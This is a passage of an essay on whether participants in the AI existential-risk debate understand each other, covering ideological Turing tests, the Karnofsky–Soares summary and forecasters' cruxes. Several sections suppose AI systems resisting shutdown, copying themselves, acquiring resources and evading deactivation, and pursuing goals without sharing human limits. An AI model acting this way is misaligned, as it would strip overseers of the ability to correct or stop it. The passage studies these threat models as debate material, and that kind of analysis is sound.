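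People also suggest motives other than money. One forum user guessed that LeCun argued carelessly because he considered himself higher in status than his opponents, but admitted to knowing nothing about him beyond one Twitter conversation. A critic who compares AI risk to religion may be objecting to proponents' claims or to their motives. In the reconstruction of Andreessen's argument, "religious speculation" means claims that nobody can test, which is an objection to the claims. The comparison becomes an attack on motives if the critic means that proponents believe in doom because they need something to believe in.

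Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. This gives a sceptical reader good reason to check whether the paper overlooks evidence of distraction, but his affiliation alone does not show that it does.

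## Ideological Turing tests and summaries the other side accepts

Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt critics' arguments without asking any critic whether the reconstructions were accurate. There are two ways to check a reconstruction. In an ideological Turing test, judges who hold a view try to tell a real believer's account of it from an opponent's imitation. With an endorsed summary, the person whose view it describes reads it, corrects it and says whether they accept it. People who argue about AI existential risk often recommend the test, but in practice they have relied on endorsed summaries.

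### Caplan's test

Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in a post for Econlib (2011). The economist Paul Krugman had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, wanted someone to measure this. He offered to join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers voting. Caplan named the test after Alan Turing's, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

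Caplan set no pass mark, but he offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman would. A natural standard is how well the voters would do by guessing. With six people in the room, a guess picks out the impostor one time in six, so a perfect impostor would get about 17 per cent of the votes. If half the voters identify him, he has done badly. When judges see one statement at a time and half of the statements are fake, guesses would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

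The judges have to hold the view themselves. One of Caplan's readers suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool other liberals much more easily than conservatives. The judges also mustn't know who is pretending. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, another libertarian, tried writing as a liberal that same month, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he pointed out that the readers had known he was a libertarian and were on their guard.

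Caplan later found a forerunner from 1972, which he describes in *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test*. Three psychologists asked students who supported or opposed the Vietnam War to write statements that a typical hawk and a typical dove on campus would endorse. Other hawks and doves then said whether they agreed with the statements meant to represent their own side. Each group rejected more of the statements written by its opponents than of those written by its own side. The judges only had to say whether they agreed with a statement, not whether its writer was faking, and the rate at which hawks rejected statements by other hawks provides a baseline.

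Someone who passes an ideological Turing test can reproduce the opposing view. Caplan considered this ability a sign of objectivity and wisdom. He also thought that a position is less likely to be true if people can explain it correctly and still reject it. *The ideological turing test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) uses the test to measure open-mindedness without relying on self-reports.

But someone can learn a view thoroughly without asking whether it is true. Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols (2024), in *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, give the example of Ron Stallworth, a Black police officer in Colorado Springs. In 1978 Stallworth persuaded members of the Ku Klux Klan over the phone that he was a white supremacist, while a white colleague played the part in person. By the end, the local chapter wanted to put him in charge. Stallworth understood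 the Klan well, but he wasn't weighing its arguments. A critic who could pass as a proponent of AI existential risk arguments would still have to say where those arguments fail.

### Democrats and Republicans

Mastroianni and colleagues ran a written version of the test in 2019. They recruited 902 Americans online, roughly half Democrats and half Republicans. The researchers randomly assigned each person a party and asked for at least 100 words explaining why they belonged to it, so about half the writers had to pretend. Writers earned a bonus if they convinced most of their readers. Another 746 Democrats and Republicans then read 16 statements each, guessed which were real, and earned up to $4 for guessing correctly.

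Democratic and Republican readers did no better than chance at telling real members of their own party from people pretending to be members. Strong partisans were as good at pretending as moderates, and writers couldn't predict which of their statements would succeed.

The readers scored poorly partly because they called too many statements real. If readers believe 60 per cent of the statements they read, a typical fake will convince a majority without being a good imitation. Readers believed the fakes about as often as they believed the genuine statements, which is better evidence that the fakes were good.

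A statistical program sorted the statements correctly about 70 per cent of the time, so the fakes differed from the real ones in ways that readers missed. Those differences may have little to do with how well the writers understood the other side. One person who tried an online version recognised a real statement because it was long and rambling and told a very specific local story.

A commenter objected that the task was too easy, since anyone can write "I am a Republican" and a paragraph isn't much harder. In a real Turing test, the judges could ask why the writer held each belief and what they made of the evidence against it. Mastroianni and colleagues agreed that questions or a 1,000-word limit might expose the fakers, but they suspected that many people would also struggle to write 1,000 convincing words about their own beliefs. They mentioned a study in which people were bad at pretending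 to support or oppose Obamacare, so success on one subject doesn't guarantee success on another.

The commenter's objection matters especially for AI risk. Americans hear both parties' slogans all the time, and a critic could easily learn to write 100 words about machines whose goals conflict with ours. Disputes about AI usually depend on what someone says after that, such as how they explain why the good behaviour of weak AIs doesn't reassure them.

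### Imitations without judges

Nobody appears to have published a test on AI existential risk in which proponents or critics judged statements without knowing who wrote them. People have imitated their opponents in debate preparation and in fiction, but without a panel of judges.

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, puts p(doom) at about 50 per cent. In July 2024 he announced that he had debated the economist Robin Hanson, who puts it below 1 per cent. To prepare, Shapira read nearly everything Hanson had written about AI doom and did what he called an elaborate ideological Turing test of Hanson's position. He admitted afterwards that this hadn't been enough to anticipate all of Hanson's answers. He did not report asking Hanson to approve the imitation.

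The debate was a better check than the rehearsal, because each man could correct the other immediately. Shapira asked whether it was fair to say that Hanson's method would usually be right, because huge disruptions are rare, but would miss one if it happened. Hanson accepted only part of this. He said that growth had sped up sharply a few times, but anyone tracking the right figures could have seen each acceleration begin. Later Hanson asked whether Shapira's main point was that people might get bad advice from AI. Shapira said this was not a good characterisation. He was imagining a person who presses "enter" on a plan that the AI then carries out by itself and nobody can stop.

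These corrections helped find a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the main issue. Hanson watches how quickly AI takes over jobs and expects to see a warning in those figures. Shapira expects AI's general ability to achieve goals to rise so fast that the warning would come too late. They still disagreed, but a listener could see which expectation each view depended on.

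Zack Davis, who writes on LessWrong, instead invented both speakers in *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023), a debate between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia produces a conversation in which GPT-4 agrees to let her shut it down. Doomimir replies that this is role-play, and that if you captured an intelligent alien and made her act in a play, her obedient lines would not tell you whether she planned to rebel after the show. Some of what Doomimir says comes from real people, including "The genie knows, but doesn't care", which is almost exactly the title of Bensinger's 2013 essay. But he is a composite, so no single pessimist could approve him as a portrayal of their own views.

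Readers corrected it in the comments. One said that Davis had missed the points they would have put "front-and-center", and drafted a replacement in which the optimist is called Simon Strawman. Simon's opponent points out that typing "I need to shut you down" into a chat window doesn't shut anything down, so the model's polite answer is little evidence of what it would do if someone actually tried to shut it down. The replacement strengthened the pessimist's case at the expense of Simon's, which another reader called too weak. This reader wrote that a better optimist would give the model a command that supposedly deletes it, tell it to shut itself down, and see whether it used the command.

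Another reader thought the alien actress was a terrible explanation of why chatbots are nice. Someone answered that very few "doomers" believe current chatbots have a hidden motive for being nice. The first reader then quoted Yudkowsky's answer to a question about how a highly capable language model could kill everyone, in which he compared training one to capturing a species of fast-thinking aliens and bombing them whenever their output was wrong. This shows that a leading pessimist does compare language models to aliens. But he was asked about a highly capable model, so the quotation doesn't show that he thought the chatbots of 2023 had hidden motives.

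Davis cut part of one of Doomimir's lines after a reader objected. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (Davis, 2024), Simplicia returns to Doomimir's door, says their last conversation was "kind of all over the place", and asks to discuss just a couple of points.

A proper test could adapt the experiment with hawks and doves. Critics and proponents would each write 1,000 words making the case for AI existential risk, and proponents would read the statements with the names removed and say which they agreed with. Proponents disagree so much that they would reject many of each other's statements too. If they rejected 40 per cent of proponents' statements and 55 per cent of critics' statements, only the 15-point difference would count against the critics. The judges would also need a chance to ask questions. Many judges would still recognise the best-known writers by their style.

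### Karnofsky and Soares

The most detailed summary on AI risk that the other side has approved is by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. In late 2022 he showed Soares drafts of a series of articles about AI risk, and Soares told him he had left out one of the main difficulties of alignment. After they discussed it at length online, Karnofsky summarised the exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), and the two revised the summary until both were reasonably happy with it. Karnofsky thought they had probably spent more time on the summary than on the conversation.

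They began with what they agreed on. A powerful AI is dangerous if it pursues things that are useful for almost any goal, such as resources and not being switched off, and doesn't reliably avoid obviously terrible actions, such as releasing a bioweapon. They also agreed that if developers reward AIs for impressive results beyond human ability, the AIs will probably learn to avoid only the terrible actions that their overseers can catch. Soares wrote beside this section, "Seems broadly right to me!"

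Karnofsky hoped a gentler kind of training might work. The test case was an imagined model, about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, that learns to predict human writing. Developers then use a very small amount of further training to make it act exactly like one alignment researcher, Alice. Since Alice is safe, a perfect imitation of her should be safe too.

Soares expected the imitation to go wrong when Alice reaches the edge of human knowledge. To predict what she does next, the model has to learn habits such as stepping back to ask what the larger goal is, removing obstacles and keeping options open. Human writing has many examples of these habits, which work for almost any goal, but fewer that distinguish a decent Alice from a selfish one. Alice doesn't murder people for their money, but neither would a selfish Alice who wanted to conquer the world, because it would be a bad plan. The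 model could therefore become good at pursuing goals well before it reliably shared Alice's limits. Soares broadly endorsed this account of his view, though he said he would have used different words.

Karnofsky published the finished summary without its earlier drafts, so readers can't see everything that Soares corrected. The original fault was that the articles had left the difficulty out. Some of Soares's later clarifications appear in the text. When Karnofsky wrote that the AI would modify itself, Soares added that he meant developing new concepts and ways of thinking, as human researchers do, not rewriting its own code. Karnofsky put Soares's confidence in this argument at about 85 per cent, and Soares added that he was much more confident in doom because there were several separate routes to it. Refuting this argument would therefore remove only one of his reasons for expecting doom.

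Karnofsky and Soares still disagreed afterward. Karnofsky thought an AI could do excellent alignment research while being "dumb in many ways" and not reflecting much on its goals, and that a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach it not to do anything egregious. He accepted that the danger was possible but thought it much less likely than Soares did. He had not understood the argument before and now found it more reasonable than the one he had associated with MIRI, but he wasn't sure his p(doom) had changed.

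They also discussed what might change their minds. Karnofsky said Soares should reconsider if AIs trained by roughly the methods of 2023, and still silly in many ways, became the main contributors to respectable alignment papers without any disaster. Karnofsky would reconsider if AIs were often the lead authors of papers as interesting as an average one in *Science* or *Nature*, but produced nothing similar on alignment. Soares was less optimistic about getting a clear signal, because he thought much of the alignment work other people admired was hopeless. Karnofsky recognized that if they disagreed about whether a paper was good, both might feel vindicated.

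Even with the approved summary, a later reviewer couldn't see why Karnofsky thought it would be fairly easy to train an AI to avoid catastrophic acts. The reviewer guessed he was assuming that an AI would never build world-conquering nanobots because no alignment researcher in its training data had done so. Karnofsky had said nothing like this. Soares had checked the account of his own argument line by line, but the summary gave Karnofsky's reasons much more briefly.

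### Ngo and Yudkowsky

Ngo and Yudkowsky had tried a more open method in 2021, debating on Discord with Soares as moderator. Ngo and Soares kept running summaries in shared documents where others could reply. MIRI published the summaries with the complete transcripts, as the introduction to the first dialogue explains. Readers can therefore check these summaries against what the two men said, which they can't do with Karnofsky's.

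However, a running summary is endorsed only once the person it describes accepts it. The final discussion in the series opens with more summaries of the debate and comments on them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, later revised his summary before publishing it in the *Alignment Newsletter*. MIRI planned to close the series with a public question session with Ngo, Yudkowsky and several others. The session gave readers more chances to ask what someone meant, but it could not replace a short statement of the disagreement that both men accepted.

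### Should critics understand an argument or improve it?

Bensinger (2022), *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, argues that people who disagree should usually try to pass each other's ideological Turing tests, look for cruxes and learn about the subject. He doesn't care whether they can imitate an opponent's jargon, as long as they can correctly describe the opponent's beliefs and reasoning. He says that what somebody believes is a question of fact, and that replacing an opponent's mistaken belief with a better one makes both the mistake and the real belief harder to see. He thinks steelmanning is useful mainly for coming up with new ideas.

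He is harsher about "charity", because people use the word to mean being friendly, reading accurately or improving an argument. They can also call a criticism uncharitable when it makes their conclusion sound absurd, and so avoid ever saying what they really meant.

Bensinger quotes two people who disliked having others steelman, or improve, their arguments. Karnofsky wrote in 2017 that the steelman versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Yudkowsky complained that steelmanning "usually ends up as weakmanning by comparison", since someone who doesn't know the real argument may well replace it with a worse one. He made an exception for people who say openly that they are describing what would be plausible on their own assumptions, because this reveals those assumptions.

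Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, replies that he usually wants to know about the world, not about someone else's picture of it. He couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception and doesn't think learning how is worth his time. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass as him before they criticise his ideas, because that would make it harder for them to tell him about his mistakes. He thinks people should treat flawed arguments the way a programmer treats a colleague's flawed suggestion for improving a program, by fixing it and using it. He would ask someone to restate his view mainly if they kept distorting it.

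Davis is right that someone can make a useful criticism without being able to pass the test. For example, the reader who questioned Bostrom's sum about future lives only needed to know how to multiply. But a proponent who says "nobody holds this" is making a claim about people, and improving the argument can't test that claim. Bouchard had made a similar point to Tristan about repairing Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for them.

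One commenter on Davis's reply suggested that steelmanning is best for positions rather than people. That division is sensible if critics say whether they are addressing a position or a person. The same commenter admitted that, after just rereading the reply, they still couldn't pass Davis's test well enough to state his case.

Bensinger's advice is also hard to follow. A year after giving it, he and other MIRI writers answered a claim Barnett had not made. A commenter, Linch, wrote the summary that Barnett largely endorsed. If the MIRI writers had first restated Barnett's claim in their own words and waited for him to confirm it, he could have corrected them before they argued against it.

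## Adversarial collaborations and what they found

Bensinger wanted people to restate an opponent's view before arguing with it. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, paid 22 people to do this as part of an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, under rules both sides accept. Half of them thought AI might well destroy humanity this century, and half thought it very unlikely. For eight weeks they summarised each other's views, argued, and looked for events that would change their minds. The institute published its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in March 2024. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), a later version, appeared in the December issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*.

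### Who took part

The institute had already run a similar exercise in 2022, a tournament in which it asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) to persuade one another about threats to humanity. At the end, the median expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Neither group had changed the other's views much. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also considering a dozen other questions.

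The 2023 study was partly a test of that suspicion. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the team expected them to put the risk above 10 per cent. The team began looking for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. It also chose people on both sides for being collaborative, so these participants were probably better at understanding opponents than most people who argue about AI in public.

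The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also had to read a series of essays by Karnofsky, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The study was therefore a better test of whether sceptics change their minds after learning the case for AI risk than of whether concerned people change theirs after hearing the case against it.

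Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The team defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than what many proponents fear. It excludes a future in which machines hold all the power and billions of people live comfortably as their dependants.

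### How far the forecasts moved

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability to an AI takeover scenario that the definition of catastrophe did not cover. By the end, the most worried sceptic gave a forecast of 2 per cent and the least worried member of the concerned group gave 2.4 per cent, so the two groups' forecasts still did not overlap.

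Participants in other adversarial collaborations have reported more changes of belief. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of the scholars surveyed reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run studies together and could look at the results, whereas the forecasters could only exchange arguments about events that had not happened yet.

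### Did they misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues measured understanding informally. Every two weeks, a sceptic and a concerned participant talked by video, usually with a moderator, and each summarised the other's view. In a final survey, participants named the three best arguments on each side. The team grouped the answers by theme and compared the arguments each side gave for its own view with those its opponents gave for it. Nobody scored how closely the two sets matched, so this was a much looser check than an ideological Turing test. The team did not ask participants whether the other side had understood them.

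The sceptics made six main arguments for themselves:

- Many things would have to go wrong in a short time for humanity to die out by 2100.
- Killing everyone is hard.
- Theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples.
- People will probably learn to align and control AI.
- There is too little evidence that AIs will want to harm large numbers of people.
- The year 2100 is too soon.

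The concerned group's version includes the first four but leaves out the last two, though a few people touched on them. One, for example, wrote that killing everyone "probably requires that the AI actively wants to kill everyone".

Those two omissions matter because both concern points the participants disputed. In an appendix, Rosenberg and colleagues sort the participants' written disputes into four areas: whether AI will advance far enough by 2100, how commonly AIs will have goals that favour killing everyone, how hard it will remain to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The missing arguments belong to the first two. Each person could name only three arguments, so some omissions were inevitable, but a summary can match most of an opponent's list and still miss much of the dispute.

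The sceptics did slightly better, listing five of the concerned group's six arguments: the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of alignment, the pressure on companies to be careless, the weakness of historical statistics as a guide to something new, and instrumental convergence. They missed the argument that survival also requires many things to go right. One sceptic, whom the report calls Blake, wrote in an opponent's voice and complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

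The sceptics also named an argument that the concerned group seldom used: people should guard against terrible outcomes even when they are unlikely. Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent does not need this argument. The sceptics meant it as praise for the other side's case, but it is close to what critics mean when they call that case a Pascal's mugging.

Some older misreadings also persisted. Flint, another sceptic, wrote that one of the best arguments for concern was that AIs would "almost certainly attain super-sentience" before 2100 and have us at their mercy. The concerned participants had written about AIs' abilities and goals, not about whether AIs would feel anything. Gus, also a sceptic, wrote that the risk of extinction was a risk of "sentience", but avoided Searle's mistake by adding that one might just call it independent agency.

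The straw man charge came up on the project's online forum. Eve, a sceptic, posted an argument by Andrei Plakhov, a technical lead at the Russian company Yandex. Plakhov argued that no real engineer would tell a machine to make as many paperclips as possible. They would ask for a lot of paperclips in a limited time at a limited cost, and the reward would level off as the number grew. He argued that such a machine might steal, dodge taxes or injure workers, but would gain nothing by taking over the world.

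Wesley, from the concerned group, answered that most of Plakhov's piece attacked a straw man, a view that worried machine learning researchers "basically don't hold". According to Wesley, Plakhov asked in the first part how AIs could kill us if they were "too dumb to know what we meant". This was itself a misdescription, because Plakhov had written that a machine could well be very clever and still carry out its owner's wish literally, and had referred doubters to Bostrom's book.

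Wesley did answer the argument, citing a paper that found reasons to seek power even in agents with limited goals. Eve objected that the paper never mentioned regularisation, the technical term for the kind of limit Plakhov had in mind, and Wesley replied that its results covered such limits anyway. Eve then apologised for the heated tone. Three days after the initial accusation, they agreed that it would be useful to discuss how much danger comes from an AI's incentives to avoid being switched off, a question they could investigate.

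In a recorded call, Wesley had more trouble with Blake's view. Blake put the chance of existential catastrophe at about one in a thousand, but thought AI might become able to kill everyone and wasn't confident that people would invent adequate safeguards in time. Wesley could not reconcile these three views. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for countless possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake said this was perhaps a fair characterisation. Wesley asked why humans should survive in nearly all of those possibilities. Wesley then said Blake was betting on happy endings that nobody could describe, and added, "I realize that's a straw man. But that's what it feels like". Wesley knew Blake's arguments but could not see how they led to Blake's estimate, and the survey did not test whether anyone could.

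Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Of the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were not. Some participants on both sides said their opponents misunderstood them or had their facts wrong.

In their summary, Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the gap, but in their conclusion they call it "strong". "Moderate" seems right. By the end, the sceptics clearly knew the main arguments for AI risk and had hardly changed their minds. This counts against the idea, raised by Field's survey, that scepticism comes mainly from unfamiliarity. But two lists can match well even if people remain as puzzled by each other as Wesley was by Blake.

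### How to score a crux

A good crux has to be both important and uncertain. The median sceptic's estimate would rise about tenfold if two AI disasters killed large and growing numbers of people by 2030, but sceptics thought this so unlikely that they expected to learn little from waiting to see whether it happened. The team and the participants thought of about 250 possible cruxes. The team turned 33 of them into questions that took about ten minutes each to answer, and four into questions that took about an hour.

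Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25 per cent and gives some event a 20 per cent chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the participant's estimate will fall to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7. The two must average out to the present estimate:

0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

If the average were lower, the participant would already expect to become less worried, and ought to lower the estimate now.

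The score is the share of the participant's uncertainty that the answer would remove. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question with probability *p* can be measured by its entropy,

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*),

which is 1 when the odds are even and 0 when the answer is certain. At 25 per cent it is 0.811. After the crux resolves it will be 0.335 or 0.878, which comes to 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.769 on average. The crux removes 0.042 of 0.811, or about 5 per cent. An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it.

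This example is about as good as any of the questions. On each participant's best question, the median score was 5.3 per cent in the concerned group and 9.5 per cent among the sceptics. The table gives the median answers to six of the questions. The figures in a row can come from different people, so they don't always average out as they do in the example.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
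|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their p(doom) | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
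| Superforecasters expect a technology that could kill everyone by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, each group would learn most from whether people it already trusted had changed their minds. The median sceptic would not change their forecast at all if alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk. "They seem to think very differently to me," Gus explained. That question would probably push the groups further apart, because the researchers probably won't halve their estimates, and the concerned group will then become more worried while the sceptics' views stay the same.

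Participants on the same side also interpreted the same event in opposite ways. The team asked what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2070. Five of the concerned participants said they would be more worried, because AI that powerful could be dangerous. Six said they would be less worried, because people would evidently have kept it under control. A critic who says that proponents see explosive growth as a sign of doom would be right about fewer than half of this group.

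### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

The most promising question for bringing the sceptics and the concerned participants together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". In its short or long form, it was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs with one participant from each group.

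The middle pair on this question were Blake, at 0.2 per cent, and Yael, at 22.9 per cent, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found these abilities, Blake would move to 0.22 per cent and Yael to 30.5, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael would drop to 19.4 per cent, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. The pair's combined forecasts give a 22 per cent chance that evaluators would find the abilities. The team calculated, on its logarithmic scale, that learning the answer would remove 5.35 per cent of the disagreement, or about 1.2 points.

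Both sides would worry more if the abilities appeared, so the crux does not bring them to a middle position. Most of the expected narrowing comes from Yael relaxing a little if the abilities don't appear. Sceptics also had little room to predict a bigger change in their own views. Someone at 0.1 per cent can't consistently give more than a 10 per cent chance to later reaching 1 per cent, since 10 per cent of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent. 2030 is also a long way from 2100. Several cruxes together might close more of the gap, but the team didn't ask how people would respond to combinations. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't by itself settle the crux, which also covers copying and evading shutdown.

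### A thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the team asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant gave a 40 per cent chance that AI would cause at least one of these harms within a thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) made this its headline finding.

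The groups differed mainly about timing. The concerned group put the chance at 35 per cent before 2100 and 1 per cent between 2200 and 3023, while the sceptics put it at 7.6 and 20 per cent for the same periods. Both groups thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But their median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and decisions not to deploy some powerful systems.

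The agreement is real but limited, because people can reach similar totals across a broad list of harms while fearing different things, and nobody has shown that anyone can forecast a thousand years ahead. Still, the agreement shows that "sceptic" was a misleading label for some of these people. Gus wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Blake put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes because Blake was concerned too. Another sceptic thought that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. Anyone who accepts that is a proponent for policy purposes, whatever their forecast.

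### Different starting points

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within a lifetime. The concerned group thought it was the claim that people would live safely alongside machines much cleverer than themselves, given that the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents.

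Teshi, a concerned participant, described the difference as one between "default-success" and "default-failure". Sceptics list what must happen for humanity to die and multiply the probabilities, while concerned participants do the same for what must happen for humanity to survive. Harms later pointed out to Bentham's Bulldog that multiplying enough steps can make either outcome look unlikely. The choice of list therefore determines much of the estimate before anyone discusses AI.

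The two groups also trusted different evidence. Sceptics wanted demonstrations and gave little weight to long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group thought historical frequencies were a poor guide to something so new. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that each side may therefore find the other's answers frustrating. For example, someone in the concerned group may look for a refutation of instrumental convergence and find a reminder that prediction is hard, while a sceptic who asks exactly how the catastrophe would happen may get a general argument.

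*Why They Disagree*, the INSEAD analysis of debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the premises behind such disputes into those about definitions, facts, causes and morals. Its starting point is that the two sides remain divided even though both want to avoid catastrophe and have AI benefit people. The forecasters likewise had a fixed definition and broadly shared values but still disagreed about what AI would cause.

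### How much weight the forecasts can bear

The study's 22 participants can't represent everyone who argues about AI. The sceptics were mostly professional-quality forecasters, not public critics such as LeCun or Marcus. No concerned participant initially put the risk above 65 per cent, so nobody shared Yudkowsky's near-certainty. The study therefore doesn't show whether his critics understand him.

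People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about escalating AI disasters, their median estimate of the risk after such disasters was 37 per cent. In the longer version it was 17 per cent, lower than their starting estimate. They also expected new policies to have little effect on their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of the attention from policymakers.

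A September 2025 follow-up to the earlier tournament found that both experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated near-term progress, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent chance to benchmark results that were later achieved. This weakens the sceptics' argument that AI will take longer than people expect. It is much less informative about whether powerful AI would kill everyone, and the experts, who were more worried, had also underestimated progress.

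### A statement both sides signed

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) used a different method. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, several people who had written either *AI 2027* or the "normal technology" essay looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together, drafted a joint statement, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. They published it that November. Unlike the forecasters' survey answers, the statement was checked and accepted by both sides.

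They agreed on 11 points, several of which depend on the idea of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best people but faster and cheaper. They wrote that AI will be a normal technology that spreads gradually until strong AGI exists, but that the result will not be normal at all if somebody builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. They expected AI to match experts on most existing benchmarks soon, but would not be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They thought AI would matter at least as much as the internet.

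They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned, and that today's AIs should not control critical systems. They supported independent audits, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government, and thought that rapidly improving AI in secret could be catastrophic. A proponent who says that Kapoor and Narayanan consider alignment solved is therefore attributing to them a view they have rejected in writing.

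Kapoor and Narayanan and the *AI 2027* authors still disagree about what happens when AI automates AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls this difference "paradigmatic", because its authors expect self-improvement within two to ten years to overturn present estimates of what AI can't do. Kapoor and Narayanan think strong AGI will need real-world feedback, which will limit its pace. They expect people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least 50 years. They also expect other controls to help where alignment falls short, while the *AI 2027* authors think those controls will fail once AI becomes superhuman.

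In November 2025, both sides expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, although the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely". A year later, the team's group moved its forecasts much earlier. If Kapoor and Narayanan still hold the view they signed, the two sides now have the near-term disagreement that they looked for at the workshop and did not find.
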